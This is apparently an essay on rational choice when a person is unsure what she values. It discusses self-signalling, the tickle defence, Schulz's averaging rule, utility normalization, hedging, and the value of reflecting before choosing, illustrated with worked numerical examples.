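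The comparison works if the copies are accurate. But if the lawyer has to use the device while she still wrongly believes that music is worth only 2 to her, she will program herself to get only that much from it. Any later trial will then seem to confirm her belief, and she will have lost the means of discovering the error. After enough years of the new reactions, one could argue that she was no longer wrong, because her values had changed to fit. People do something milder when they train themselves to enjoy running or black coffee, and they should then put less weight on that enjoyment as evidence of what they wanted before.

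### Reading one's own actions

People also draw conclusions about their values from what they do. In Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec's model of self-signalling, an action brings utility from its consequences and also diagnostic utility, which is the pleasure or pain of learning something about oneself. A dieter who goes to bed hungry suffers from the hunger but also takes it as a sign of willpower, and the pleasure of seeing that sign can outweigh the discomfort.

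Suppose an evening of cello practice is worth −1 to the lawyer for its own sake. She would love to be a true musician, and each rise of 0.1 in her credence that she is one gives her a unit of pleasure. If she thinks practising would raise that credence from 0.05 to 0.2, it brings her 1.5 units of diagnostic utility, so she practises. Practising has not made her any more musical. It may not even be good evidence that she is a musician, because if she knows she practised only to raise her credence, she should expect someone with no love of music to have done the same.

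An action can be evidence about a person's values only if her values influence it by some route other than her beliefs about them. This is true of a stored-utility agent, because the hidden table drives every choice, but not of a purely adaptive agent. The lawyer stays in law because her credence that music is worth 8 to her is only 0.05, and she would stay whether it was worth 8 or 2. If she looks back on her career and thinks "I must love law, or I wouldn't have stayed", she is counting the same belief twice. Suppose she took each further year in law to be twice as likely if music was worth 2 as if it was worth 8. Her credence would fall from 0.05 to below 0.001 in six years without any new evidence about her values.

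Real people presumably act on their beliefs about their values in some cases and not in others. The lawyer may choose her career based on what she believes about herself and still find that she has walked home past the music shop again. Unlike the career choice, the walk gives her some evidence about her values.

### The tickle defence

Whether an agent can learn about its desires from its own actions also matters in the long dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Both theories weight the utility of each outcome by a probability, but they use different probabilities (Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state of the world *given that the agent performs the action*, so it favours actions that would be good news. Causal decision theory uses the agent's probabilities for states that the action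 can't affect, so it counts only what the action would bring about.

The standard example is an imaginary brain lesion that causes cancer and also makes people like smoking. Smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise a person who would enjoy a cigarette not to have one, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Most people find this advice foolish, since abstaining won't change whether she has the lesion.

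The tickle defence is meant to show that evidential decision theory does not give this advice. The lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. Someone who notices her craving (the "tickle") therefore already has the evidence about the lesion that smoking would give her. If 60% of people with her craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke, then smoking leaves her credence that she has it at 60%. Since she would enjoy smoking, she should smoke according to both theories.

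Ellery Eells generalized this in the 1980s. He argued that a hidden cause can affect a rational person's actions only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, her action gives her no further information about the cause, and the two theories agree. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells as making it a condition of the argument that the decision maker "knows what his beliefs and desires are". *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the same assumption and adds that a person might gain this knowledge by watching herself deliberate.

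David Lewis replied in 1981 that this asks too much. He accepted that the problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But a theory of decision should also advise the many people who cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* holds that uncertainty about one's own credences and utilities is actual and not merely possible, and the argument from slow change supports the same conclusion. Huttegger is more troubled that Eells never made clear how the beliefs and desires in question arise during deliberation. Huttegger's own repair makes the theories agree except when a person expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

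Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* shows what happens to an agent with no tickle. A factory has built equal numbers of two types of robot. One type gets 10 units of utility from smoking, and the other loses 1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. A robot of either type counts being destroyed as a loss of 100. The robots are stored-utility agents. Each one calculates with its own utility function, but the part of it that holds its beliefs can't access that function or observe the calculation, so a robot can learn its type only from what it does.

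If the robots follow causal decision theory, the smoke-lovers smoke, since smoking gains them 10 and doesn't affect the hunter. If they follow evidential decision theory, they almost never do. They can't all abstain, because then robots would smoke only by accident, smoking would not be evidence of being on the list, and a smoke-lover would have no reason to hold back. They can't all smoke either, because then smoking would be strong evidence of being on the list. One reader worked out the equilibrium. With equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the accidental rate. Smoking then raises a robot's credence that it is on the list from 0.5 to 0.6, which lowers its expected utility by 10 and exactly cancels the gain from smoking.

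So a stored-utility agent's ignorance of its own values can affect its choices as well as what it says about those values. Under evidential decision theory, this ignorance can lead the agent to give up something it wants in order to avoid learning that it wants that thing.

Another reader objected that a smoke-lover calculates the chance that it is the other type, but values the outcome by its own hidden utility function even in that case. An adaptive robot would use each type's own utilities. With a credence of 0.5 in each type, it would expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 from smoking, and the risk from the hunter would be the same whether or not it smoked. Robots of both types would therefore smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type. The robots that don't like smoking would lose 1 unit each, which is the usual kind of loss when an adaptive agent makes a mistake.

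Causal decision theory doesn't protect stored-utility agents in every case either. A commenter on Demski's example described an enchanted sword that torments evil people with itching, in a kingdom where half the people are good and half are evil but nobody knows which they are. A good person values wielding the sword at +10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil. An evil person has nothing to gain from it. A good woman who follows causal decision theory expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 and leaves the sword alone, although it would have served her well. If she followed evidential decision theory, she would take it, reasoning that only a good person would want to. The commenter thought that leaving it was the right decision given what she knew. He added that a real person would have more evidence, since she could imagine holding the sword and notice whether the thought gave her a warm feeling.

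## Choosing when one is unsure what one values

The lawyer weighted each value that a year of music might have for her by its probability, just as the traveller did with her doubt about the connecting flight. Schulz turns this into a general rule in *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*. An agent first works out the expected utility of an option under each utility function that might be hers. She then averages the results, weighting each by her credence that the function is her own:

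value of option A = Σ P(Uᵢ) × EUᵢ(A),

where the sum runs over the possible utility functions Uᵢ, and EUᵢ(A) is the expected utility of A under Uᵢ.

Suppose the traveller is no longer sure of her tastes. She has a credence of 0.9 that her utilities are the ones she started with (Cardiff 1, Bangkok 0.75, Amsterdam 0) and 0.1 that she would like Bangkok best (Bangkok 1, Cardiff 0.4, Amsterdam 0). The airline has not yet posted its strike warning, so the chance that her second flight leaves is still 0.8.

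| Flight and tastes | Probability | Cardiff ticket | Bangkok ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight leaves, she likes Cardiff best | 0.72 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Flight leaves, she likes Bangkok best | 0.08 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Flight fails, she likes Cardiff best | 0.18 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Flight fails, she likes Bangkok best | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.752 | 0.775 |

When she was sure of her tastes, the Cardiff ticket scored 0.8 and Bangkok 0.75. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she is wrong about them, Bangkok scores higher. The calculation is the same as in ordinary expected utility, except that each state of the world now includes a fact about what she wants.

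### Why use the same rule

Most philosophers who discuss rules of this kind write about moral uncertainty. In their version, the agent averages an option's "choiceworthiness", meaning how good it is according to each moral theory she takes seriously. Many of their arguments also apply to doubts about what one wants.

One argument for the rule is that, as Makins points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, we use the same decision theory for doubts about the weather, elections and financial markets. Anyone who wants a different theory for doubts about value therefore needs to give a reason. The rule also takes account of what is at stake. Drivers wear seatbelts even though they probably won't crash, and it seems just as sensible to avoid a small chance of doing something one would deeply regret.

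Another argument for using one rule for both kinds of doubt is that people may not be able to tell which kind they have. Katherine may hesitate because she doesn't know how tiring a second baby would be, or because she doesn't know whether she wants that life at all. If the two doubts called for different rules, she would have to sort them out before she could choose. The philosopher Luca Zanetti, writing on the London School of Economics website, finds the moral version of this argument unconvincing. He argues that someone torn between two moral theories must know what they imply, so she can tell how much of her doubt is moral. This reply is weaker for doubts about what one wants, because a buyer who changes her mind after a test drive may never find out whether the reason was the car or her own tastes. Zanetti also observes that risk analysts sometimes treat chance variation differently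 from gaps in knowledge, so doubts about value would not be the only exception to a single rule.

Schulz suggests that a long-run argument may also be available. Over many choices, an agent who follows the rule should gain on average roughly what the rule predicts. The argument works for a hundred lawyers with separate doubts, or for one person with many unrelated doubts. It works less well when the same doubt affects choices throughout a person's life. A gambler who rolls a die every day can expect good and bad luck to even out, but if Katherine is wrong about how much family life matters to her, she will err in the same direction every time.

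The formula also needs a correction in some cases, because it assumes that the facts don't depend on what the agent values. Suppose the lawyer could audition for an orchestra and has a credence of 0.5 that she values music. If she does, she will practise hard and has a 0.8 chance of succeeding, and success will be worth 10 to her. If she doesn't, her chance is 0.3 and success will be worth 2. Failure is worth 0 and staying in law is worth 4 in either case. Her overall chance of success is 0.55, and putting that figure into the formula gives

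0.5 × 0.55 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 2 = 3.3,

so she stays in law. With the right chance for each set of values, the audition is worth

0.5 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 4.3,

and she should go. Schulz acknowledges that the rule ignores such connections and says that one could modify it along the lines of evidential or causal decision theory.

Some philosophers have used the same connection against the view that what a person ought to do depends on her doubts about facts but not on her doubts about value. They argue that if her doubt about the facts depends on her doubt about value, nobody can count the first and ignore the second. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, replies that existing versions of this argument fail, though stronger ones can be found.

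### A common scale

The average in the traveller's table tacitly assumes that a unit of one utility function is equal to a unit of the other. If the second function counted for only half as much, the Cardiff ticket would win by 0.736 to 0.725.

Katherine's decision shows how much can turn on this. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that a second child would be worth +2 to her, compared with not having one, and a credence of 0.4 that it would be worth −6. The average is

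0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2,

so she should not have the child. Now multiply the first function by three. It still represents the same preferences, but it now puts a second child at +6, and the average becomes

0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = +1.2,

so she should have the child. Nothing about Katherine has changed.

Multiplying both functions by three would not have changed the ranking. Nor would adding a constant to one of them, since this raises every option's average by the same amount. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian 2021) notes that the rule requires comparing differences in value across the functions, but not levels. Doubt about whether a flight will leave requires no such comparison, because a single utility function covers both outcomes.

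Economists face the same difficulty when they compare utility between people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, gives the example of Alice, who has preferences about coffee and tea, and Bob, who has preferences about beer and vodka. Given only their utility functions, it is meaningless to say that Alice's preference between her two drinks is twice as strong as Bob's preference between his.

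Schulz thinks the problem may disappear when the possible functions all belong to one person. If someone wonders whether she prefers an option greatly or only slightly, she plausibly has in mind a single scale that includes both answers. Katherine can also ask how disappointed she would be without a second child if she wanted one, and how much she would regret having one if she didn't. Schulz's answer largely follows the philosopher Jacob Ross, who noted that attitudes such as disappointment can be warranted to a greater or lesser degree.

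This is convincing when a person is unsure only how much something matters to her. Dietrich and Jabarian distinguish doubt about one parameter, such as how steeply to discount the future, from doubt about the whole principle of evaluation, and say comparisons are easier when the possible valuations are of a similar type. Masha, the atheist who still plans lunch around "meat or dairy?", would have a harder time than Katherine. If she still cares about the rule, mixing meat and dairy is a serious breach, and if she doesn't, only the taste of the food counts. To average over these possibilities, she needs to know how many good lunches would make up for one breach. A believer and an atheist would be disappointed by different things, and it isn't clear whose disappointment should set the scale for comparing them.

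The answer also depends on what utilities are. If they measure the strength of a desire, there may be a fact about how strong Katherine's desire for a child would be if she had it. If they only summarize her choices, as constructivists hold, there is no such fact, because utility functions that differ only by a factor of three summarize the same choices.

### Setting the scale by arithmetic

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose setting the scale without measuring how strong any desire is. They rescale the functions so that the utilities in each have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. They argue that this is the most plausible way to give every person or theory equal influence. With only two options, this makes the gap between them the same size under both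 functions. Katherine's +2 and −6 become, say, +1 and −1, and the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so she should have the child.

Now suppose her employer offers her a posting abroad, which would be worth −2 under the first function and −3 under the second. She would never take it, since staying at home without a second child is worth 0 under both. But the offer changes how widely the utilities spread. Measured in standard deviations (the square root of the variance), a second child is now worth about +1.22 under the first function and −2.45 under the second, and the average is

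0.6 × 1.22 − 0.4 × 2.45 ≈ −0.25.

So by this method, she should now not have the child, because of a job she was always going to refuse. Ted Lockhart's older method, which instead gives every function the same highest value and the same lowest value, leads to the same reversal here.

A fixed list of options would prevent the reversal, but someone would have to decide what belongs on it. The fault is hard to avoid. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another member of the group about this work, notes that no rescaling method can ignore irrelevant options if it also respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one function decide everything. It adds that the group found no method that was clearly best.

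Giving the functions equal weight is also less attractive than it sounds when they represent one person's possible desires. Katherine thinks that a second child would either please her a little or make her very unhappy. She should take that difference into account, but equalising the variances erases it. The method seems better suited to someone who has no idea how her possible desires compare in strength.

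### Acting on the likeliest values

Katherine could avoid the comparison by acting on the values she most probably has. Her credence that she wants a second child is 0.6, so under this rule she should have one. Schulz would accept that advice only if Katherine had no reason to think that her preference for a child would be weak and her preference against one strong, but in this example she does have such a reason.

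The advice also depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose her credence of 0.6 splits into 0.3 that a child is worth +1 and 0.3 that it is worth +3. The most likely value function is then the one that assigns a child −6, so the advice reverses even though she is as confident as before that she wants a child.

She could avoid this by asking which option is more probably the better one, ignoring by how much. But with three options this can lead in a circle. Take a man who gives a credence of one third to each of these rankings of places to live:

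1. City, suburb, village
2. Suburb, village, city
3. Village, city, suburb

He is two-thirds confident that he prefers the city to the suburb, two-thirds confident that he prefers the suburb to the village, and two-thirds confident that he prefers the village to the city. Voting theorists have methods for breaking such cycles. Zanetti mentions one that treats each theory as a voter and picks the option whose worst defeat against any rival is smallest. In this example the worst defeats are all equal, so the method can't choose among the three options.

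### Asking how much one would want it

Makins offers a different remedy for the moral case. He argues that an agent should ask how much she would desire an option, supposing that a given moral theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it, as the usual approach does. She can then average the strengths of her own desires, which are all quantities of the same kind.

His example is a lottery winner who can give her winnings to a malaria charity or to her family. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view, on which giving to the charity has a value of 1,000 and giving to the family 10. She has a credence of 0.6 in another view, on which the values are 40 and 60. The ordinary average, which weights these values by her credences, is 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. But even if she were convinced of the impartial view, she might want to help strangers only a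 little more than her relatives. Suppose the strength of her desires would be 60 for the charity and 40 for the family if she were convinced of the impartial view, and 30 and 60 if she were convinced of the other. Averaging these desires instead gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42 for the charity and 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52 for the family, which favours the family.

This also weakens the problem of swamping, in which an improbable theory determines the choice because it assigns an option enormous value. Zanetti imagines an agent who is 99% confident that option C is worth 100 and option A is worth nothing. If the agent gives 1% credence to a theory that puts A at 9,999, A's average value is 99.99, which exceeds C's average of 99. On Makins's proposal, A gets this higher average only if the agent would want A that much were the theory true. Instrumental rationality doesn't require her to, though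 Makins grants that she may deserve moral criticism for caring too little.

The philosopher Richard Bradley objects that a supposition is the standpoint from which a person judges an option, so we can't compare a desire under one supposition with a desire under another. Makins replies that people compare beliefs in this way. We can sensibly ask, for example, whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test. He also uses Bradley's own example of wanting to go to the beach on a sunny day but not on a rainy one.

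Neither example quite answers Bradley. Beliefs under different suppositions share a scale because probabilities always run from 0 to 1, but desires have no such endpoints. In the beach example, the weather changes while the person's values stay the same. Similarly, the lottery winner can suppose that a moral theory is true and consult desires she already has.

Katherine can't do this so easily. If she asks how much she would desire a second child, supposing that she desired one, the answer is whatever strength of desire she supposed. Makins's proposal works because moral theories and desires are separate, so the desires can supply a scale for the theories. If Katherine is unsure of her desires, she would need some further attitude to supply the scale, and she might be unsure about that too.

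Katherine may have to accept that more than one scale is reasonable. Horton and Ross propose in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* that an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to some permissible preference. They propose this partly because the usual rules can't handle agents who give some credence to indeterminate theories of value. If Katherine could permissibly count a unit of the first function as equal to anything from one to three units of the second, their view would permit her either to have the child or not. That gives her little guidance, but it may be correct if nothing about her settles which scale is right.

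### Telling doubt from intensity

Even with a common scale, an observer couldn't work out from Katherine's choices how unsure she is. She might have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and utilities of +2 and −6. But she would act in the same way with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 and utilities of +3.6 and −3.6, because each credence multiplied by its utility comes to the same amount:

0.6 × 2 = 1/3 × 3.6 = 1.2

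0.4 × (−6) = 2/3 × (−3.6) = −2.4.

The two descriptions also match in all her other choices. The second description multiplies the whole first function by 1.8 and the whole second function by 0.6. Each function still represents the same preferences, and every option keeps the same average. A woman who probably wants a child a little therefore behaves the same as a woman who probably doesn't want one but would want it more strongly if she did.

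New evidence doesn't separate them. Suppose Katherine spends a day with a friend's newborn and has a feeling that is three times as likely if she wants a second child. By Bayes' rule, her average on the first description becomes

(0.6 × 3 × 2 − 0.4 × 6) / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4) = 1.2 / 2.2 ≈ 0.55.

On the second description it becomes

(1/3 × 3 × 3.6 − 2/3 × 3.6) / (1/3 × 3 + 2/3) = 1.2 / 1.67 ≈ 0.72.

Both women now decide to have the child. The evidence multiplies the products in both descriptions in the same way, so any evidence that changes one woman's decision also changes the other's.

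An observer can separate a person's beliefs about ordinary facts from her desires by offering her bets. If she would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain is likelier. This assumes that $100 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry. To test Katherine's credences about which utility function is hers, the observer would need a prize worth the same to her under either function, and choosing one means deciding how the two functions compare. He would also need to find out which function was hers to settle the bet.

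Dietrich and Jabarian give a related reason against simply adding values to Savage's states. The state would then determine the utilities, and they think this would undermine a theory that needs beliefs and values as independent ingredients.

Katherine can still choose, because both descriptions lead to the same decision. But the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to know whether she is wrong about her values. If she does want a second child, then with a credence of 0.6 she rightly thinks it more likely than not that she wants one, while with a credence of 1/3 she thinks it more likely that she doesn't. Her choices can't show which credence she has, so finding out would take other evidence, such as a report of how confident she feels.

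### Caution about luck and caution about oneself

Many people would rather have something fairly good for certain than an even chance of something very good or nothing. Dietrich and Jabarian show that if such people are also unsure what they value, the instruction to maximize expected value is ambiguous.

Their example has two options, which one can picture as summer plans. A woman can go on a silent retreat that she knows all about. It will be worth 4 to her if she values solitude and 0 if she doesn't, and she has a credence of 0.5 in each. Or she can enter a ballot that gives her an even chance of a place on a mountain trek. A place would be worth 4 to her whether or not she values solitude, and losing would be worth 0. Both plans give her an even chance of 4 or 0, but she is unsure about her values with the retreat and about the result of the ballot with the trek.

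She is sure that caution is right. Under either set of values, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth only 1 to her, although the average is 2. Dietrich and Jabarian describe four ways for her to take the expectation:

| Rule | How she reasons | Retreat | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Values each plan, with its risks, under each set of values, then averages over the sets | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post | Values each final outcome under each set of values, then averages over everything | 2 | 2 |
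| Ex-ante | Combines all her doubts into one gamble, then values the gamble | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | Values her doubt about how good each outcome is, then averages over outcomes | 1 | 2 |

The standard rule, which most of the literature uses, has the same form as Schulz's. Under this rule she prefers the retreat, even though she is cautious and the two plans are equally risky, because her caution is part of each set of values and applies only to gambles within that set. The retreat is a certain 4 if she values solitude and a certain 0 if she doesn't, so her caution doesn't lower its value under either set. The risk appears only when she averages over the two sets, and averaging carries no penalty for risk. The ballot is a gamble under both sets, so her caution lowers its value to 1 under each.

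Whether this can happen depends on what the numbers measure. Suppose she expresses her caution by taking the square root of each value before averaging. An even chance of 4 or 0 then scores (2 + 0)/2 = 1, the same as a certain value of 1. If she also takes square roots when averaging over the values she might hold, the retreat scores 1 too, and she no longer prefers it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities resemble the square roots because they come from choices among lotteries and already reflect any dislike of gambling. The traveller's 0.75 for Bangkok may therefore partly measure her dislike of gambling.

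Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all four rules agree if she is certain that the value of a gamble is just the average value of its outcomes. If value is nothing more than von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, this condition holds automatically. They think few people could be certain that a gamble's value is just this average, and anyone with some doubt has to choose between the rules.

They don't say which rule is best. The standard rule seems hard to defend in this example. She dislikes the chance of a worthless summer, and it is hard to see why she should mind that chance less when it comes from not knowing her own values than when it comes from a ballot. A defender could reply that her only caution is the caution in her possible values, and that she would not object to the retreat as a gamble under either set of values.

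Zanetti describes the opposite case, an agent who is neutral about ordinary risk but very averse to relying on one method of comparing theories. Such an agent would try several methods, including equal variances and equal ranges, and pick an option that does well enough under a reasonable selection of them. Katherine would have learned little from this, since the results of both methods reversed when her employer offered the posting.

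Dietrich and Jabarian also compare doubt about one's values with a thought experiment in political philosophy, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be or what they will value. John Harsanyi thought they should maximize expected utility, while John Rawls thought they should make the worst outcome as good as possible. If not having a second child counts as 0 on both of Katherine's functions, then under Rawls's rule she should not have one, since the worst outcome of having one is −6. This would be so even if her credence in that outcome were only 0.01, which makes the rule very cautious for deciding whether to have a child.

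### Compromises between possible values

Averaging often favours an option that none of the agent's possible values would put first. Suppose a man has equal credence in two sets of values and can live in the city, a small town or the country. The numbers come from an example in which Zanetti compares two moral theories:

| | If he values city life | If he values country life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
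| City | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Small town | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Country | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Philosophers use the term "hedging" for weighing options in this way, by how probable each view is and how strong its reasons are. Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues against the moral version in *Against Moral Hedging* (2015). He gives a counterexample to the claim that a morally uncertain agent should maximize expected moral value, and the counterexample also applies to a larger family of rules. He suggests that these rules fail because they all falsely assume that moral value can be meaningfully compared across theories.

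If he is right about the comparisons, the small town's score of 80 has no meaning either, because it adds units of city value to units of country value. But hedging doesn't require an exact comparison. If one unit of country value is worth *k* units of city value, the averages are 50 for the city, 40 + 40*k* for the town and 50*k* for the country, and the town comes first whenever *k* is between 1/4 and 4. The man therefore needs only a rough idea of how his possible desires compare, while Katherine needs a more precise one because doubling the weight of the first function changes her answer.

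So the argument succeeds only against people who can't make even rough comparisons. That leaves room for a position like what Tarsney calls a moderate defence of hedging in *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017). The position seems more promising for a person comparing her own possible desires than for someone comparing two unrelated moral theories.

According to Schulz, Nissan-Rozen also worries that averaging gives agents the wrong kind of motive. The man would move to the town because of its score, not out of love for city or country life. Schulz finds this way of reasoning entirely natural. That seems right, at least for wants, because people torn between two things often settle for some of each without feeling they have betrayed either.

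### Turning doubts about values into doubts about facts

Schulz's rule treats what an agent wants as one more fact she is unsure about. In *Types of Uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler (2013) examine when uncertainty about values can be converted into uncertainty about facts, and what drawbacks this has.

Some apparent doubts about value can easily be treated as doubts about facts. A person who doesn't know how much she would like to win a Porsche may not know how fast, safe or comfortable it is. She can replace "win a Porsche" with several more detailed outcomes and assign a probability to each. But she could know the car's full specifications and still not know whether speed matters more to her than comfort.

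One way to turn the remaining doubt into doubt about facts is to say that it concerns her tastes, which are facts about her. They find this plausible for cars, where she might discover by experiment how much she cares about speed. They find it implausible for someone deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing, because she has no settled taste to discover, and whichever she practises will help create one by teaching her to appreciate its skills.

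Schulz's formula ignores any effect of actions on preferences. One could simply replace each credence with one that depends on the action, but that could change the question. Suppose Katherine is 95% confident that she would love a second child once she had one. The average is then 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 6 = +1.6, so by the revised formula she should have the child. But that average is based on what she would want after having the child, and she was asking what she wants now.

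Doubt about facts can also be converted into doubt about value. A walker may be unsure whether an umbrella will keep her dry, because it might have holes or the wind might turn it inside out. She can list these possibilities as states of the world and try to give each a probability. Or she can describe the outcome vaguely, as "having an umbrella in the rain", and be sure of getting it but unsure how good it is.

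Bradley and Drechsler conclude that people can convert one kind of uncertainty into another only by making it more severe. They call uncertainty mild when a person can make a precise judgment, and severe when she has only enough information for a partial or imprecise one. If Katherine's wants are treated as facts, she needs a probability for each possible set of them, and she may have no good grounds for choosing 0.6 over 0.5 or 0.8. A second child has a positive average only if her credence in the first function is above 0.75. If she can say only that this credence is between 0.4 and 0.9, the average could be anything from −2.8 to +1.2.

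They also consider states of the world that a person has never thought of. She can add a catch-all state for "anything else", but she can't say how probable it is or what her actions would lead to in that state. Similarly, Katherine may want something that isn't on her list, and a catch-all utility function gives her no number to put into the average.

Bradley and Drechsler point out that someone with mild doubts about her values may not need to list possible utility functions. For example, if she can't tell which of two goods she should value more, she might choose a mixture of them over a large quantity of one. Her doubt then shows up in an ordinary utility function, and she can maximize expected utility as usual. For severe doubts, they recommend working with a set of utility functions and discarding any that experience or deliberation rules out. They suggest several ways to evaluate an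 option with such a set, including by its average utility, its lowest utility, or a weighted average of its highest and lowest utilities.

All of these again compare numbers from different functions, so they need a common scale. Without one, Katherine can still reject any option that every function in the set ranks below some other option. This rules out the posting abroad but doesn't settle whether she should have a second child.

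## When it pays to reflect on one's values before choosing

Katherine could try to find out whether she wants a second child before she decides. A well-known theorem helps explain when such a delay is worthwhile. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice. Frank Ramsey had proved a special case in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson anticipated the result in 1931.

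### Free information about what one wants

Suppose the lawyer has to choose permanently between law and music. As before, law is worth 5 to her and music either 8 or 2, but now she has a credence of 0.5 in each. If she chooses now, she can expect 5 whichever she picks, because music also averages 5. If she can first find out what music is worth to her, and loses nothing by doing so, she will choose music if it is worth 8 and law if it is worth 2, so she can expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5.

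Good's proof compares the same two calculations for any number of options and possible answers, as Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out. An agent who chooses without the information gets the best of several averages, and an agent who learns first gets the average of several bests:

max(0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2, 5) = 5

0.5 × max(8, 5) + 0.5 × max(2, 5) = 6.5.

The upper figure can never exceed the lower one, since an agent who has learned the answer could always ignore it. Information is worth nothing if no answer would change the choice. The lawyer who gave music only a 0.05 chance of being worth 8 would gain 0.15 from a full answer. She would gain nothing from an evening with the choir if this were her only choice, because even if the evening moved her, the expected value of music would still be only about 2.8. Her decision never to try music doesn't conflict with the theorem,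 because a trial would have taken her a year.

This argument avoids part of Katherine's difficulty with scales. Tripling one of her possible utility functions reversed the advice about whether to have a child, but it doesn't reverse the advice to find out first. On her original numbers, her expected utility is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 with a full answer and 0 if she decides now. After the tripling, the figures are 3.6 and 1.2. The size of the gain depends on the scale, but she gains in both cases because a full answer lets her do what is best under whichever function is hers.

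The theorem requires the agent to update by Bayes' rule and then maximize expected utility. Neither learning the answer nor choosing an option may change the facts that determine how well the options turn out, and learning must not change what the options are worth. In Schwarz's example, someone prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys the suspense. Reading a plot summary first would spoil the suspense and lead her to choose the biography, so she does better not to read it. Self-knowledge can similarly lower an option's value. A man who loves playing the piano for friends may enjoy it less once he has asked himself whether he does it to be admired.

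In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes a person would take if she had no evidence about where the money was, and has put a dollar in that box. The person is then offered a note that has a 90% chance of naming the right box. If she chooses without reading the note, she can expect the whole dollar, but if she reads it, she will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. According to causal decision theory, she should refuse to read it.

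Good's theorem also assumes that the agent has thought of all the relevant possibilities. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that information can have negative value for an agent who hasn't, even if she understands her options and has correct credences about the events she is aware of. Her awareness can vary with what happens, and she may misinterpret what that variation reveals.

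### Splitting an option into finer ones

Katherine may not have thought of every way of having a second child, or asked herself how much she would want each. London and Mohseni extend the theory to agents like her who draw finer distinctions among their options and evaluate each one, a process they call value refinement.

They use a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, each with a probability and a utility. An agent can then split an act such as "go into music" into "go into music and perform" and "go into music and teach". Let A be the agent's best option at present and U₀(A) its current utility. After reflection, the two ways of doing A will have utilities u₁ and u₂, and *q* will be the probability of doing A in the way worth u₁, given that the agent does A. The agent doesn't yet know any of these three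 numbers, but it has credences about them that must meet two conditions:

- **Reflection condition:** U₀(A) = E[*q*u₁ + (1 − *q*)u₂], where E is the average over everything reflection might show. Today's valuation of A equals the valuation the agent expects to have after reflection.
- **Uncertainty condition:** the agent gives some probability to u₁ and u₂ being different.

London and Mohseni prove that if refinement is free, the best option after refinement has a strictly higher expected utility than the best option now. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers exceeds any average that gives some weight to both. So the larger of u₁ and u₂ is, on average, higher than *q*u₁ + (1 − *q*)u₂. By the reflection condition, the expected value of this weighted average is U₀(A), the most the agent could expect before refinement.

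Suppose law is worth 5 to the lawyer and music 6. If she went into music without further thought, she would be equally likely to end up performing or teaching. She expects to learn by reflecting that one of these is worth 9 to her and the other 3, but she can't yet say which. The reflection condition holds, since 9 and 3 average 6. After reflecting, she can choose the one worth 9, so she gains 3 compared with going into music without reflecting.

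She gains this from reflecting only if choosing music now commits her to an even chance of performing or teaching. If she could enter the profession and choose between them later, once she knew which she preferred, music would already be worth 9 to her and reflecting now would add nothing.

Reflection usually takes time and effort. London and Mohseni show that if each round brings the same loss in time and effort but a smaller expected gain than the one before, the agent should continue until the next round's expected gain is less than that loss. If successive rounds would gain 3, 1 and 0.4 and each brings a loss of 0.5, the lawyer should reflect twice, for a net gain of 3. But the gains from reflection don't always shrink. If the first round would gain only 0.2 but lead to a distinction worth 2 in the second, she would not start under this rule, although both rounds together would bring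 a net gain of 1.2. She also has to estimate these gains before she knows what distinctions she will draw, and her estimate may be poor.

### Expecting to find that one was wrong

The reflection condition does not allow for a woman who expects to find that she overrates status. Suppose she now values a promotion at 8 and staying in her present job at 6, but expects that after honest reflection she would value the promotion at only 5. London and Mohseni would say that a rational agent already values it at 5. Similarly, a driver who knows that her speedometer reads five miles an hour too high should subtract five now rather than wait for a repair.

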